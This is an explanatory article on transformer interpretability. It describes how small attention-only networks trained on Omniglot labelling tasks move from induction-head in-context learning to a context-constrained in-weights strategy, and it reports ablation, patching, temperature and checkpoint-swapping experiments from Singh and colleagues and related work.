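# How in-context and in-weights strategies share and hand over circuits in transformers

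## In-context learning, in-weights learning and the circuits behind them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as words or images, and predicts what comes next. Most current language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, slightly after each batch of examples to improve its predictions, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. A trained transformer can therefore get an answer from the regularities stored in its weights or from the sequence it is currently processing, which researchers call the context.

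Suppose a network is trained on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a number as its label, and that during training K always has the label 17 and R the label 52. In the training sequence K 17, R 52, K, the network has to predict the label of the last character, the query. In-context learning (ICL) produces 17 by matching the query to the earlier K and copying the label that follows it, without changing the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) produces 17 from an association between K and 17 that training has stored in the weights, so it doesn't need the context. K is a class of images, and each drawing of a K is an exemplar of that class, so the query and the earlier K are usually different drawings.

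Both strategies give 17 on this sequence. We can distinguish them by testing the model on sequences that never occur in training, but not by measuring its accuracy on the training data.

| Test sequence | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL |
|---|---|---|
| K 17, R 52, K ? (as in training) | 17 | 17 |
| K 0, R 1, K ? (labels replaced) | 0 | 17 |
| K 52, R 17, K ? (labels swapped) | 52 | 17 |
| M 8, R 52, K ? (no K in the context) | nothing to copy | 17 |

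Here, a strategy is a way of solving the task, identified by the model's behaviour on test sequences like these. A circuit is the set of network components and connections that carries out a strategy. Much of the work on how one strategy gives way to another uses small transformers and two toy tasks. One is the labelling task above, and the other uses sequences of states from a mixture of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one.

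### How a transformer moves information

The network first turns every item in the sequence into a vector, a list of numbers. It then keeps one running vector for each position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back in:

final vector = input vector + the sum of all attention outputs and all MLP outputs

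A final matrix converts the last layer's vector at the query position into one score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can estimate how much each one contributed to a logit. The residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, and all the layers write into the same ones, so two strategies may interfere with each other there.

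Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. From the vector x(s) at each position s, a head computes a key k(s) and a value v(s), and from the vector at the current position t it computes a query q(t). (This query is a vector inside the head, and the name has nothing to do with the query character at the end of the sequence.) Three matrices of weights do the converting. The attention from t to s is then

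a(t, s) = exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(r)/√d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over every position r up to and including t. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention, and a further matrix writes the total into the residual stream at t. Queries and keys thus settle where the information comes from, while values settle what information moves, and Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable.

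Feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each position separately. An MLP projects the position's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MLPs often transform features and retrieve stored facts, while attention mostly routes and combines information across positions. This division is rough, since attention heads also have weights and can store associations in them.

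Depth is valuable because it allows composition, in which a head in a later layer reads what an earlier head wrote. This is called K-composition when the earlier output feeds the later head's keys, Q-composition when it feeds the queries, and V-composition when it feeds the values. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it carries from there.

### What one layer can do, and what takes two

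Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a table of bigrams (which token tends to follow which) plus a collection of skip-trigrams. A token is a single item of the input, such as a word or a label. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". An attention head attends from B back to A because its weights give that pair a high score, and the information it moves from A raises the logit of C. In most of the heads they examined, C was the same token as A, so the head made an earlier token more likely to be repeated where it seemed plausible.

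These rules have a characteristic flaw. A head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends to "keep" and reads the same information from it whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The rules also don't depend on what was next to the earlier token. In the labelling task, a head could learn that K goes with the label 17, attend from the query to a 17 anywhere in the context, and copy it to the output. We call such a head a skip-trigram copier. Given K 52, R 17, K, it answers 17 even though 17 now follows R, because it doesn't use the token before the label.

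The induction circuit does use that fact, and it needs two attention layers. For the sequence A B … A, where the correct prediction is B, it works as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies what it finds there. The vector at B now carries two pieces of information: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second A. Its keys come from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B reads "preceded by A". This is K-composition.
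3. Query and key match, and the head's attention goes to B.
4. The head's value carries the identity of B to the current position, and the output matrix turns it into a higher logit for B.

Step 2 is why two layers are needed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vector at B contains no information about A before any head has acted. A single layer can therefore only score how well A and B go together in general, which it has to learn in training, so it is again limited to a skip-trigram.

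Muşat and colleagues also found these steps in the weights. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on item-label pairs, leaving out the MLPs because the task does not need them. In the first layer, the scores between positions lay mostly just off the diagonal of the matrix, so each position attends to the one before it. In a simplified version of the network, they proved that training from all-zero weights on idealised data can only move the parameters along 19 directions, however large the network is. Only three of these grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the label that has picked up the matching item, and one outputs that label. When they trained only those three parameters, the circuit formed slightly faster than before. Their analysis also shows that formation time grows with the square of the context length.

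The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it should work on tokens that have never appeared together, which gives a clean test. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and raise the logit of whatever it attends to. Some heads that pass this test also do looser matching. One head in a 40-layer language model put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same template as the current line but used different words. The labelling task needs this kind of looser matching because the two drawings of a K are not identical.

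Olsson and colleagues then argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for large ones. They also saw signs that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reaches the same behaviour by another mechanism, called Q-composition. In this mechanism, the earlier head finds where the current token last occurred and copies that position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Researchers can therefore identify a strategy from behaviour on test sequences, but they need other evidence to identify the circuit.

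### Taking a network apart

To find the circuit, researchers intervene on the network while it runs. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output to test whether the behaviour remains. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for later layers.

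Removing an early head can change the answer in two ways, because the head may write something useful for the output or may change where later heads attend. Elhage and colleagues separated these effects by freezing attention. They recorded every head's attention in the intact network, then ran it again with some outputs removed while keeping attention as recorded. Any damage that remained could not have come from changes in attention. Variants of this method fix a later head's keys, values or queries instead, to measure each kind of composition.

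Activation patching is more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Parts of the network that encode only that the prompt is an English sentence about a location have the same activations in both runs, so patching them doesn't change the answer.

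The direction of an activation patch determines what it tests. Putting activations from an altered input into a normal run shows which components are necessary, because replacing them breaks the behaviour. Putting activations from a normal run into an altered one shows which are sufficient to restore it. In the induction circuit, the induction head depends on a previous-token head, so corrupting either one breaks the answer. But restoring the induction head's output is enough to repair it, because that output already reflects the previous-token head's contribution. A researcher who ran only the second test could therefore miss the earlier head. The first test can miss components that work in parallel, because if either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active only when another head fails,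 making up in one study for about 70% of the lost effect.

When a transformer has both ICL and IWL available on its training sequences, one can still supply the 17 after the parts behind the other are knocked out. Interventions are therefore most informative on test inputs where the strategies disagree, such as K 52, R 17, K. These inputs lie outside the training distribution, so they show what the network does when its usual regularities fail, which may differ from what it relies on when they hold.

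*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in models of up to six billion parameters, patching led to different interpretations of the same network depending on the metric and how the input was altered. It also reports tentative evidence that some alterations give a network unfamiliar inputs that make it behave abnormally. Circuits are also seldom complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

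### In-context learning that comes and goes

In early work, researchers trained neural networks to learn from context by reshuffling the labels in every training sequence, so that memorizing them was useless. Large language models later turned out to learn from context without such training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which properties of the training data could be responsible.

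The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence held eight image-label pairs and a query image, and each class kept the same label throughout training. In bursty sequences, three of the eight pairs came from the query's class and three from a distractor class, so the network could not succeed by picking the most common label. The other sequences drew their images at random, so the context usually did not contain the correct label to copy. After training, the ICL test used two new classes randomly labelled 0 and 1, and chance accuracy was one half. The IWL test used familiar classes with their usual labels but included no example of the query's class in the context, and chance accuracy was usually 1 in 1,600.

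As the share of bursty training sequences rose, the network did better on the in-context learning (ICL) test and worse on the in-weights test. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did giving each class several possible labels or more varied drawings. This is as expected, since all of these changes make memorising harder or copying more useful. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, never rose above chance on the ICL test with the same data. The transformer showed both abilities when class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank x appears in proportion to 1/x^α. At α = 1, close to the value for words in natural language, it remembered the common classes and still learned new ones from context.

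Chan and colleagues noticed that in some runs ICL weakened as training went on. This is expected when part of the training data is not bursty, because copying cannot solve those sequences and the network has to memorise anyway. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ruled out that explanation by making every training sequence bursty. Their main network had 12 layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, and it trained on 1,600 classes with 20 drawings each, settings that Chan and colleagues had found strongly favourable to ICL. The main difference was that training ran for up to 50 million steps, whereas the earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000.

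ICL emerged, peaked after the point at which the earlier experiments had ended, and then declined until it was gone. This pattern is called transience. Training loss kept falling throughout, and accuracy on the IWL test slowly rose. Nothing in the training data penalised copying from the context, which always contained the answer. The network could only have learned which labels go with which images, because the design allows about 10²⁷ sequences, too many to memorise whole.

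Making the network deeper did not stop in-context learning (ICL) from fading, and an 18-layer network reached a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one. More classes gave a higher peak and a slower decline. Increasing the drawings per class from 10 to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Singh and colleagues then replaced the images with word vectors from the LLaMa language models. ICL never appeared with one random starting point, but whenever it did appear, it faded, and sooner than with images.

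Moderate L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, seemed to stop the decline in ICL. ICL lasted until the end of the runs, and IWL faded instead. Singh and colleagues infer that the ICL circuit can work with smaller weights. When the penalty was too strong, ICL faded again and IWL did not replace it.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* suggests that in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning compete for room in the residual stream. Widening the stream raised the peak of ICL and slowed its decline, but a wider network might just be better at ICL. When networks were trained on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped those that had to memorise labels but not those that had to copy them from context, which favours the competition account. Penalising the weights of the MLPs or the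 image encoder also made ICL less transient, whereas penalising those of the attention layers did not. This is consistent with memorised labels being stored largely in the MLPs. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments traced either strategy to particular heads.

One side experiment did not fit a simple handover from copying to memory. Accuracy on the IWL test had risen very slowly even though the network made no errors on its training sequences, so Singh and colleagues tried a different test. The query's class was still missing from the context, but its correct label was present, paired with the wrong image, as in M 17, R 52, K. Accuracy climbed earlier and higher than on the IWL test, so some part of the network was using the labels in the context but not their pairing with images.

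Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer, attention-only transformer, which is small enough to examine head by head. One open question was what strategy replaces in-context learning (ICL), if not plain memorization, and which heads carry it out. Another was why ICL appears at all if long training always ends with the other strategy in control.

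## Answering from memory, but only with labels in the context

In the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025, in-context learning (ICL) faded and gave way to a hybrid strategy, which they named context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network had stored in its weights which label goes with which character, but it could use that knowledge only to choose between the labels in its context. It found the right label anywhere in the context, even beside the wrong character. Unlike ordinary in-weights learning (IWL), which doesn't need the label to be in the context, CIWL almost never produced the right label when it was missing.

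### The network and its task

The network has two attention layers with eight heads each, and its residual stream has 64 dimensions. Each head's keys, queries and values have eight dimensions. Singh and colleagues flipped and rotated the Omniglot characters to get 12,984 classes and used 12,800 of them, with 20 drawings each. Every class has its own label, which never changes during training. A separate image-recognition network turns each drawing into a vector for the transformer.

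A training sequence has five items: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and the query image. One of the two pairs always shows the query's class. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that guesses at random among all 12,800 labels has a loss of ln 12,800, or about 9.5. Learning to guess between only the two labels in the context reduces the loss to ln 2, or about 0.7. Matching images or memorising them can then reduce the loss by at most another 0.7.

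Small transformers do pass through this guessing stage. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) trained a similar two-layer network on sequences with freshly shuffled labels, so that only ICL could solve them. There were five possible labels, and for a while the network gave about equal probability to the two in the context. This gave 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five. Induction heads formed only later, and accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

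On the 2025 task, a network that has learned to guess between the two labels in the context can improve through in-context learning (ICL). It can also improve through context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which it learns over thousands of sequences which of the two labels belongs with the query and ignores the images paired with them.

### Four tests for three strategies

To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues used four kinds of test sequence that never occur in training. The table lists the score a network would get if it used one strategy alone. Its examples use three classes, X, Y and Z, whose training labels are 24, 25 and 26.

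| Test | Example | ICL only | CIWL only | IWL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X 0, Y 1, X ? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IWL | Y 25, Z 26, X ? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CIWL | Y 24, Z 26, X ? | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24, X ? | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Flip test puts the two strategies in conflict. Training always paired X with 24, but in this sequence X comes with 25 and Y with 24. ICL finds the earlier X and copies the label after it, so it outputs 25. CIWL looks for the label that the weights associate with X, finds 24 beside Y, and outputs 24. The test counts the ICL answer as correct, so a score of 1 means ICL controls the output and a score of 0 means CIWL does. A score of 0.5 could mean that the two strategies are evenly balanced or that the network has learned neither and is guessing, so the Flip score can only be interpreted alongside the ICL and CIWL scores.

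A network using pure IWL would also answer 24 on the Flip test and pass the CIWL test. Only the IWL test distinguishes memory that needs the label in the context from memory that doesn't. A network that uses CIWL scores well on the CIWL test and fails the IWL test.

For the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, Singh and colleagues compared only the network's scores for the two labels in the context and counted the higher one as its answer. Chance is therefore 0.5 on all three tests, which makes their curves comparable. Neither context label is right on the IWL test, so they measured accuracy there over all 12,800 labels. Two-way scoring is lenient, because a network can be marked correct even if it gives its highest score to a label outside the context. In a run 16 times as long, they also scored the CIWL test over all 12,800 labels. Accuracy still levelled off far above the IWL score, so the network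 does give the correct label its highest score.

The CIWL test comes from the side experiment in the 2023 paper on transience. In that paper's appendix, Singh and colleagues also ran an early version of the Flip test on networks that received fixed image vectors. With 1,600 classes, the Flip score never rose above 0.5, so the mapping learned in training always outweighed the one in the context. With 12,800 classes, the score rose above 0.5 and then fell, and it began to fall before performance on the ordinary ICL test did. They still described the overall change as ICL giving way to IWL, but suggested that the network might use the context to narrow down what it remembered.

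### From one strategy to the other

In the 2025 network, the scores start flat at chance. When the second layer's circuits form, the ICL and Flip scores rise together. At the Flip score's peak, the network mostly follows the pairings in the context even when they contradict its training. The CIWL score climbs as training goes on. From about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, the network scores above chance on both the ICL and CIWL tests, so both strategies exist in the same weights. Over that period, the Flip score falls through 0.5 to 0 and the CIWL score approaches 1. ICL then disappears.

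Training used batches of 32 sequences, so the overlap lasted from roughly 94,000 to 625,000 weight updates. If the classes come up equally often, the network had answered about 230 queries on each class by the start of the overlap and about 1,600 by its end. ICL plausibly comes first because it needs only one procedure that works for every class, while CIWL has to learn 12,800 separate associations.

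Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds. Changing the order of the data made almost no difference, and changing the network's initial weights shifted the timing but not the shape of the curves. The method of encoding each item's position in the sequence mattered more. They tried three methods, and ICL emerged only when the network learned a separate vector for each position. They suspect that the other methods make previous-token heads hard to learn in such a small network. Larger networks show transience without learned position vectors.

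Adding MLPs barely changed the main result. But with five drawings per class instead of 20, a network with MLPs lost ICL and later regained it, so it was unclear what its final strategy would be. Singh and colleagues therefore limited the detailed analysis to networks made only of attention layers, and the account of CIWL below describes those networks.

### Second-layer heads as skip-trigram copiers

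To show that the second-layer heads are skip-trigram copiers, Singh and colleagues had to establish where the heads attend and what they do with the attended item.

At the end of training, each of the eight second-layer heads put an average of about 0.8 of its attention from the query position on the correct label in CIWL test sequences. This held whether the label was in the first pair or the second, and regardless of the image beside it. The heads behaved similarly on ordinary training sequences and on Flip sequences. On Flip sequences, an induction head would instead attend to the label that follows the matching image.

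Attention patterns alone don't prove copying, since a head could attend to a label and write something unrelated to it. So Singh and colleagues clamped each head's attention, overwriting it with values they chose. For each head, over 5,000 CIWL sequences, they split the attention between the correct label and the incorrect one, switched off every other second-layer head, and passed the result through the rest of the network. The more attention they forced onto the correct label, the more often the network output it, and the relationship was almost perfect. Each head therefore pushes the output towards whichever label it attends to.

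Because these heads copy, they also avoid the flaw that makes some one-layer models promote "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues explain the flaw by writing the effect of a skip-trigram as a product, f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c), where a is the earlier token, b is the current one, and c is the token whose probability changes. The head can't adjust all three together, but a copier doesn't need to, because c is always the same as a. The second factor follows the same rule for all 12,800 labels, raising the probability of whichever one the head attends to. Everything specific to a class is in the first factor, the attention score between an image and a label.

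### What the first layer contributes

The first layer's output could directly raise the right label's score, or it could provide information for the second-layer heads to use.

Singh and colleagues measured how much the first-layer heads contribute directly to the output by removing those heads' outputs while freezing the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors. Olsson and colleagues had frozen only the patterns, so removing an earlier head could still change what later heads carried. Freezing the values too leaves only the direct route from the first layer to the output. Accuracy on the CIWL test fell from 98.7% to 98.5%, so this route contributes little to accuracy.

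When they removed the first layer's output without protecting the second layer, accuracy dropped sharply. To locate the dependence, they removed the first layer's contribution to each of the second layer's three inputs in turn, leaving the other two intact.

| Second-layer input computed without the first layer | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 98.7% |
| Queries | 95.4% |
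| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |
| Chance | 50% |

The second-layer heads' queries barely depend on the first layer (very little Q-composition), so the image at the query position already contains nearly everything needed to form them. The keys and values depend heavily on the first layer (strong K-composition and V-composition). Without its contribution to the keys, the heads mostly fail to distinguish the correct label from the other one. Without its contribution to the values, they attend to the correct label but don't write it to the output in a usable form.

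These drops occur even though each label's identity is still available at its position, since the label's own vector stays in the residual stream when the first-layer heads are off. The second layer loses the form in which it learned to read that identity. Singh and colleagues think the first-layer heads learn to turn each label into a prototype, a standard vector that the second layer can work with. On this reading, the vector at label 24 comes to stand for a typical X, and a second-layer head can match the query against it much as an induction head would match the query against a real X. They say they can't easily check this directly.

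The dependence is odd because CIWL doesn't need a second layer. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same data, and it learned CIWL just as well. All of its heads attended from the query to the correct label and copied it. ICL never emerged, as expected, since an induction circuit needs two layers. This result shows that a single attention layer can store the associations between images and labels in its scores, with no earlier layer to prepare the keys or values.

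The two-layer network could implement CIWL without its first layer, but its CIWL circuit still depends on that layer through K-composition and V-composition. This dependence is left over from the induction circuit the network used when ICL was dominant, which relies on the same kinds of composition. Singh and colleagues attribute it to second-layer heads that both strategies use, while the first-layer heads change what they attend to as CIWL replaces ICL.

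### How little the network recalls without the label

At the end of the run that was 16 times as long, the network answered only 0.08% of the IWL test correctly. That is about ten times the chance rate of 1 in 12,800, but Singh and colleagues think even this small excess could be noise.

They looked for a circuit behind it anyway and found a faint one. Switching off every attention head in both layers stopped the network from using the context and left only the direct path, in which the output matrix is applied directly to the query image's input vector. On the CIWL test, this network still scored the correct label above the other context label 62.5% of the time, against 50% by chance, so it had memorised a little about which labels go with which images.

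They then disabled the direct path while keeping the heads' attention patterns and values as they were in the intact network. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7%, so the copying heads can produce the answer almost alone, and the direct path adds a small amount.

The two figures for the direct path differ so much because the tests have different numbers of competing labels. A weak association between X and 24 can often beat one other label picked at random, which is enough for 62.5%. To pass the IWL test, the same association has to beat all 12,799 other labels.

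Before introducing CIWL in a talk about the 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues asked why the IWL score was near zero and noted that earlier work had found this too. A likely explanation is that every training sequence has the correct label in its context. The network never has to produce a label it can't see, and it can bring the loss to zero by ranking the two visible ones. The 2023 paper had already suggested that this feature of the data might encourage simple copying circuits. Transformers can learn pure IWL when they have to, as 12-layer networks did in 2023 on sequences that they couldn't solve any other way.

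Pure IWL was negligible in this setup but not in every variation of it. With only 1,600 classes and five drawings of each, ICL never emerged, and pure IWL grew somewhat stronger late in training. Adding MLPs strengthened pure IWL considerably when there were few classes and few drawings. Fewer associations are also easier to store precisely. The hybrid strategy therefore seems to suit a network that has very many associations to learn and never has to use one without a hint from the context.

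### Thousands of associations in eight heads

CIWL requires the network to learn one skip-trigram for each of the 12,800 classes. The second layer has eight heads, each of which compares queries with keys in eight dimensions. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads hold the skip-trigrams in superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions or components by giving the features overlapping directions. This works best when features are sparse, that is, when few are active at once. These skip-trigrams are very sparse, because each sequence requires comparing only two labels.

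A simple model shows why that helps. Suppose that within one head, each class and its label share a direction in the eight-dimensional space, and that the 12,800 directions are random. The score between X and its own label is then 1. The score between X and any other label averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the correct label nearly always scores higher than a single wrong one. But the highest of the 12,799 wrong scores would be about 0.94, and the small differences between two drawings of X could easily raise it above the correct score. One head could therefore be fairly good at choosing between two labels but quite bad at picking one out of thousands. Trained heads may arrange their directions differently, but any arrangement in eight dimensions has to make many labels overlap.

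The evidence that the trained heads do something of this kind is indirect. Each of the eight gives the correct label about 0.8 of its attention on average, but they often differ on individual sequences, whereas heads doing the same job would tend to agree. When Singh and colleagues plotted the attention of two heads sequence by sequence, one sometimes strongly favoured the correct label where the other did not.

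The level of 0.8 is itself puzzling. If a head only has to find the right label, it should do better by giving that label all of its attention, and training had plenty of time to get it there. Singh and colleagues tested this by lowering the temperature T of a head's attention. Each attention score is divided by T before the exponential, so a lower temperature exaggerates differences between scores. For a head that attends only to the two labels, with scores that differ by Δ, the correct label gets

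attention = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

At T = 1, attention of 0.8 corresponds to Δ = ln 4, or about 1.4. Halving the temperature raises the attention to about 0.94.

When only one head in the second layer was active, sharpening its attention by lowering its temperature improved its performance. When all eight heads were active, sharpening one of them often made the whole network worse. The heads seem to depend on each other's exact levels of attention. Perhaps each head attends to the wrong label on some sequences, and the other heads outweigh its mistakes. Sharpening that head would also strengthen its mistakes, and the others might no longer outweigh them.

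The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied in 2024 worked together more simply, by adding their contributions. The strongest head could reach 98% accuracy by itself, and when it was removed, the others could make up for it almost completely. The network had only 50 classes to handle, with one drawing of each, and used a rule that works for any class, so the heads did not have to divide thousands of separate associations among themselves.

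Singh and colleagues call the superposition hypothesis speculative and their evidence preliminary, and the temperature experiment could have other explanations. Heads that train together adjust to each other's outputs, so changing the strength of one may hurt the group even if no head stores overlapping associations. The experiment shows that the heads are coupled, but not which skip-trigrams any of them holds or that a single skip-trigram is spread over several heads.

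*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) began as a search for real examples of the same phenomenon, superposition among attention heads, in language models. It describes how a model could in theory compress three tasks into two heads, and reports that language models often have many heads that seem to do the same thing on some inputs. It leaves finding clear examples to future work. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives theoretical constructions that divide the relations between items among several heads, which reduces interference when the items far outnumber the model's dimensions.

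The most direct evidence comes from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which broke the attention layers of language models into many small units, each attending between particular pairs of tokens and moving particular information. About a quarter of these units spanned more than one head. Induction, by contrast, seems to happen mostly within single heads, and the paper leaves open why some functions spread out while others don't.

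Singh and colleagues similarly propose splitting the eight second-layer heads of their own network into 12,800 sparse ones. If the original heads hold the skip-trigrams in superposition, each sparse head might respond to one class of image and attend to that class's label.

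## How the network switches strategy while keeping its second layer

Before the end of training, the second-layer heads act as induction heads and copy the label that follows the matching image. By the end, the same heads find the label that the weights associate with the query image and copy it. Singh and colleagues found that the heads' computation barely changes between the two stages. In both, the heads compare the query image with the information at each label position, attend to the label with the best match, and copy it to the output. The network switches from in-context learning (ICL) to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) because the first layer changes the information at the label positions.

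### From the previous image to the label itself

In the training sequence X 24, Y 25, X, where X and Y are images, each label can attend to itself or to any item before it. Singh and colleagues tracked where each first-layer head attended from the two label positions during training. Most of the attention went either to the image just before the label or to the label itself. While ICL was strong, some heads attended from the label to the image, as previous-token heads do. As CIWL took over, the first layer shifted to attending from the label to itself. The heads behaved much the same on training sequences as on the test sequences, including those that pair images with the wrong labels.

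These patterns only show that the two changes happened together, so Singh and colleagues also intervened. In their main run, they identified first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 as supplying ICL with information about the previous token. When they switched off these three heads in checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from around the peak of ICL, about 3 million to 15 million training sequences, the ICL score fell to chance.

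In another run, the first-layer heads could not attend to the previous token at any point in training. ICL never emerged, so it depends on that attention. CIWL emerged on nearly its usual schedule, so the network can reach CIWL without going through ICL. The CIWL circuit may depend on the first layer only because of the earlier induction circuit, but if the second layer also relied on the first in the run without ICL, the dependence would need another explanation.

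Singh and colleagues also retrained the network from the same initial weights with heads 1, 4 and 7 switched off from the start. ICL appeared slightly later than usual and faded slightly more slowly. Other heads presumably took over the previous-token role, so ICL doesn't depend on three particular heads that happened to start close to the right solution.

### What a label position contains before and after the change

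The change is clearest on the Flip sequence X 25, Y 24, X, where training had paired X with 24 and Y with 25.

While ICL dominates, the second layer handles this sequence like any other induction problem. At the label 25, the first layer attends to the preceding image, an X, and adds information about it to the label's vector. At the label 24, it does the same for a Y. The second-layer head forms its query from the final X, finds the best match at the label 25, and copies 25.

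After the change, the first layer attends from each label to itself, so what it adds depends on the label and hardly on the image beside it. In training, it has learned to add a vector at the label 25 that the second layer matches with images of Y, and one at the label 24 that the second layer matches with images of X. The second-layer head still forms the same kind of query from the final X, but its best match is now at the label 24, which it copies.

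| | While ICL is dominant | After CIWL takes over |
|---|---|---|
| First layer adds at label 25 (beside X) | information from the image of X | a code for 25 that matches Y |
| First layer adds at label 24 (beside Y) | information from the image of Y | a code for 24 that matches X |
| Best match for the query X | label 25 | label 24 |
| Output | 25 | 24 |

The handover changes where a first-layer head attends, and therefore what it copies into the label position. The second layer's matching and copying can stay the same. In the doctoral thesis *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025), Singh, the paper's first author, identifies another step between the two layers, in which the second-layer head takes its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream. This step can also stay the same, as long as the first layer writes its new information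 where the second layer already reads its keys.

The values may need to change less. In the network that Singh and colleagues trained on shuffled labels in 2024, which could only use ICL, the first layer's heads had two separate roles. Three were previous-token heads. Removing them while holding the second layer's attention fixed left accuracy at 99.85%, so they mattered almost only for where the second layer attended. Removing the other five while holding the second layer's values fixed left accuracy at 99.32%, so those five mattered almost only for what it copied. If the first-layer heads in the 2025 network are divided similarly, the heads that prepare labels for copying could keep doing so through the handover, and only the heads that feed the keys would need to change.

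### Why both strategies can coexist

A simplified model of one second-layer head shows how the network can move gradually from one strategy to the other. Let α be the share of first-layer attention that goes from a label to the image before it, and β the share that goes to the label itself. Let m be the strength of the match between the query and another drawing of the same class, and p the strength of the match between the query and the code for its training label. Treat every mismatch as zero. The second-layer head then gives the two labels these scores:

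| Sequence | Score of the label beside X | Score of the label beside Y |
|---|---|---|
| Training: X 24, Y 25, X | αm + βp | 0 |
| Flip: X 25, Y 24, X | αm | βp |

In training sequences, both contributions support the same label. The network can therefore rely less on the image and more on the label without getting these sequences wrong, as long as βp grows while αm shrinks. In Flip sequences, the contributions support different labels, so the head follows the context while αm is larger than βp and the label learned in training once βp is larger. This matches the overlap period, when the network scores above chance on both the ICL and CIWL tests while the Flip score falls below 0.5.

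Most of the attention from a label goes to these two places, so α and β sum to roughly 1 within a head, and a head can increase one only by reducing the other. Singh and colleagues therefore locate the competition between the strategies in the first layer and their cooperation in the second. But the constraint applies to each head separately, and the first layer has eight heads, so some could in principle have kept attending to the previous image while others attended to the label. The constraint alone doesn't explain why ICL disappears completely.

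### Exchanging weights between checkpoints

To check that the first layer drives the handover, Singh and colleagues built networks that combined weights from two checkpoints of the same run. They took the input embeddings (the learned vectors that represent items and positions) and the first layer from one checkpoint, and the second layer and the output matrix from the other. They then ran each combined network on the test sequences without further training.

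One experiment replaced the second layer of every earlier checkpoint with the second layer from the end of training. After the initial period in which all the scores are flat, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the original ones. ICL rose and fell, CIWL rose, and the Flip score peaked and dropped to 0, all at the usual times. At the checkpoint where the Flip score peaked, the original network mostly followed the pairings in its context. The final second layer came from a network that always ignored those pairings, but it followed them when it received input from that checkpoint's first layer.

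In the other experiment, the first half of a chosen checkpoint replaced the first half of every later one. The scores stopped changing from that point on. If the chosen checkpoint mostly used ICL, the combined networks kept using ICL, even with a second half from much later in training, when the original network had switched to CIWL.

We can summarise both results by writing B(s, t) for the behaviour of a network whose first half comes from time s and whose second half comes from time t. If T is the end of training, then

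B(t, T) ≈ B(t, t) for every t after the initial flat period

B(s, t) ≈ B(s, s) for the chosen values of s and every later t

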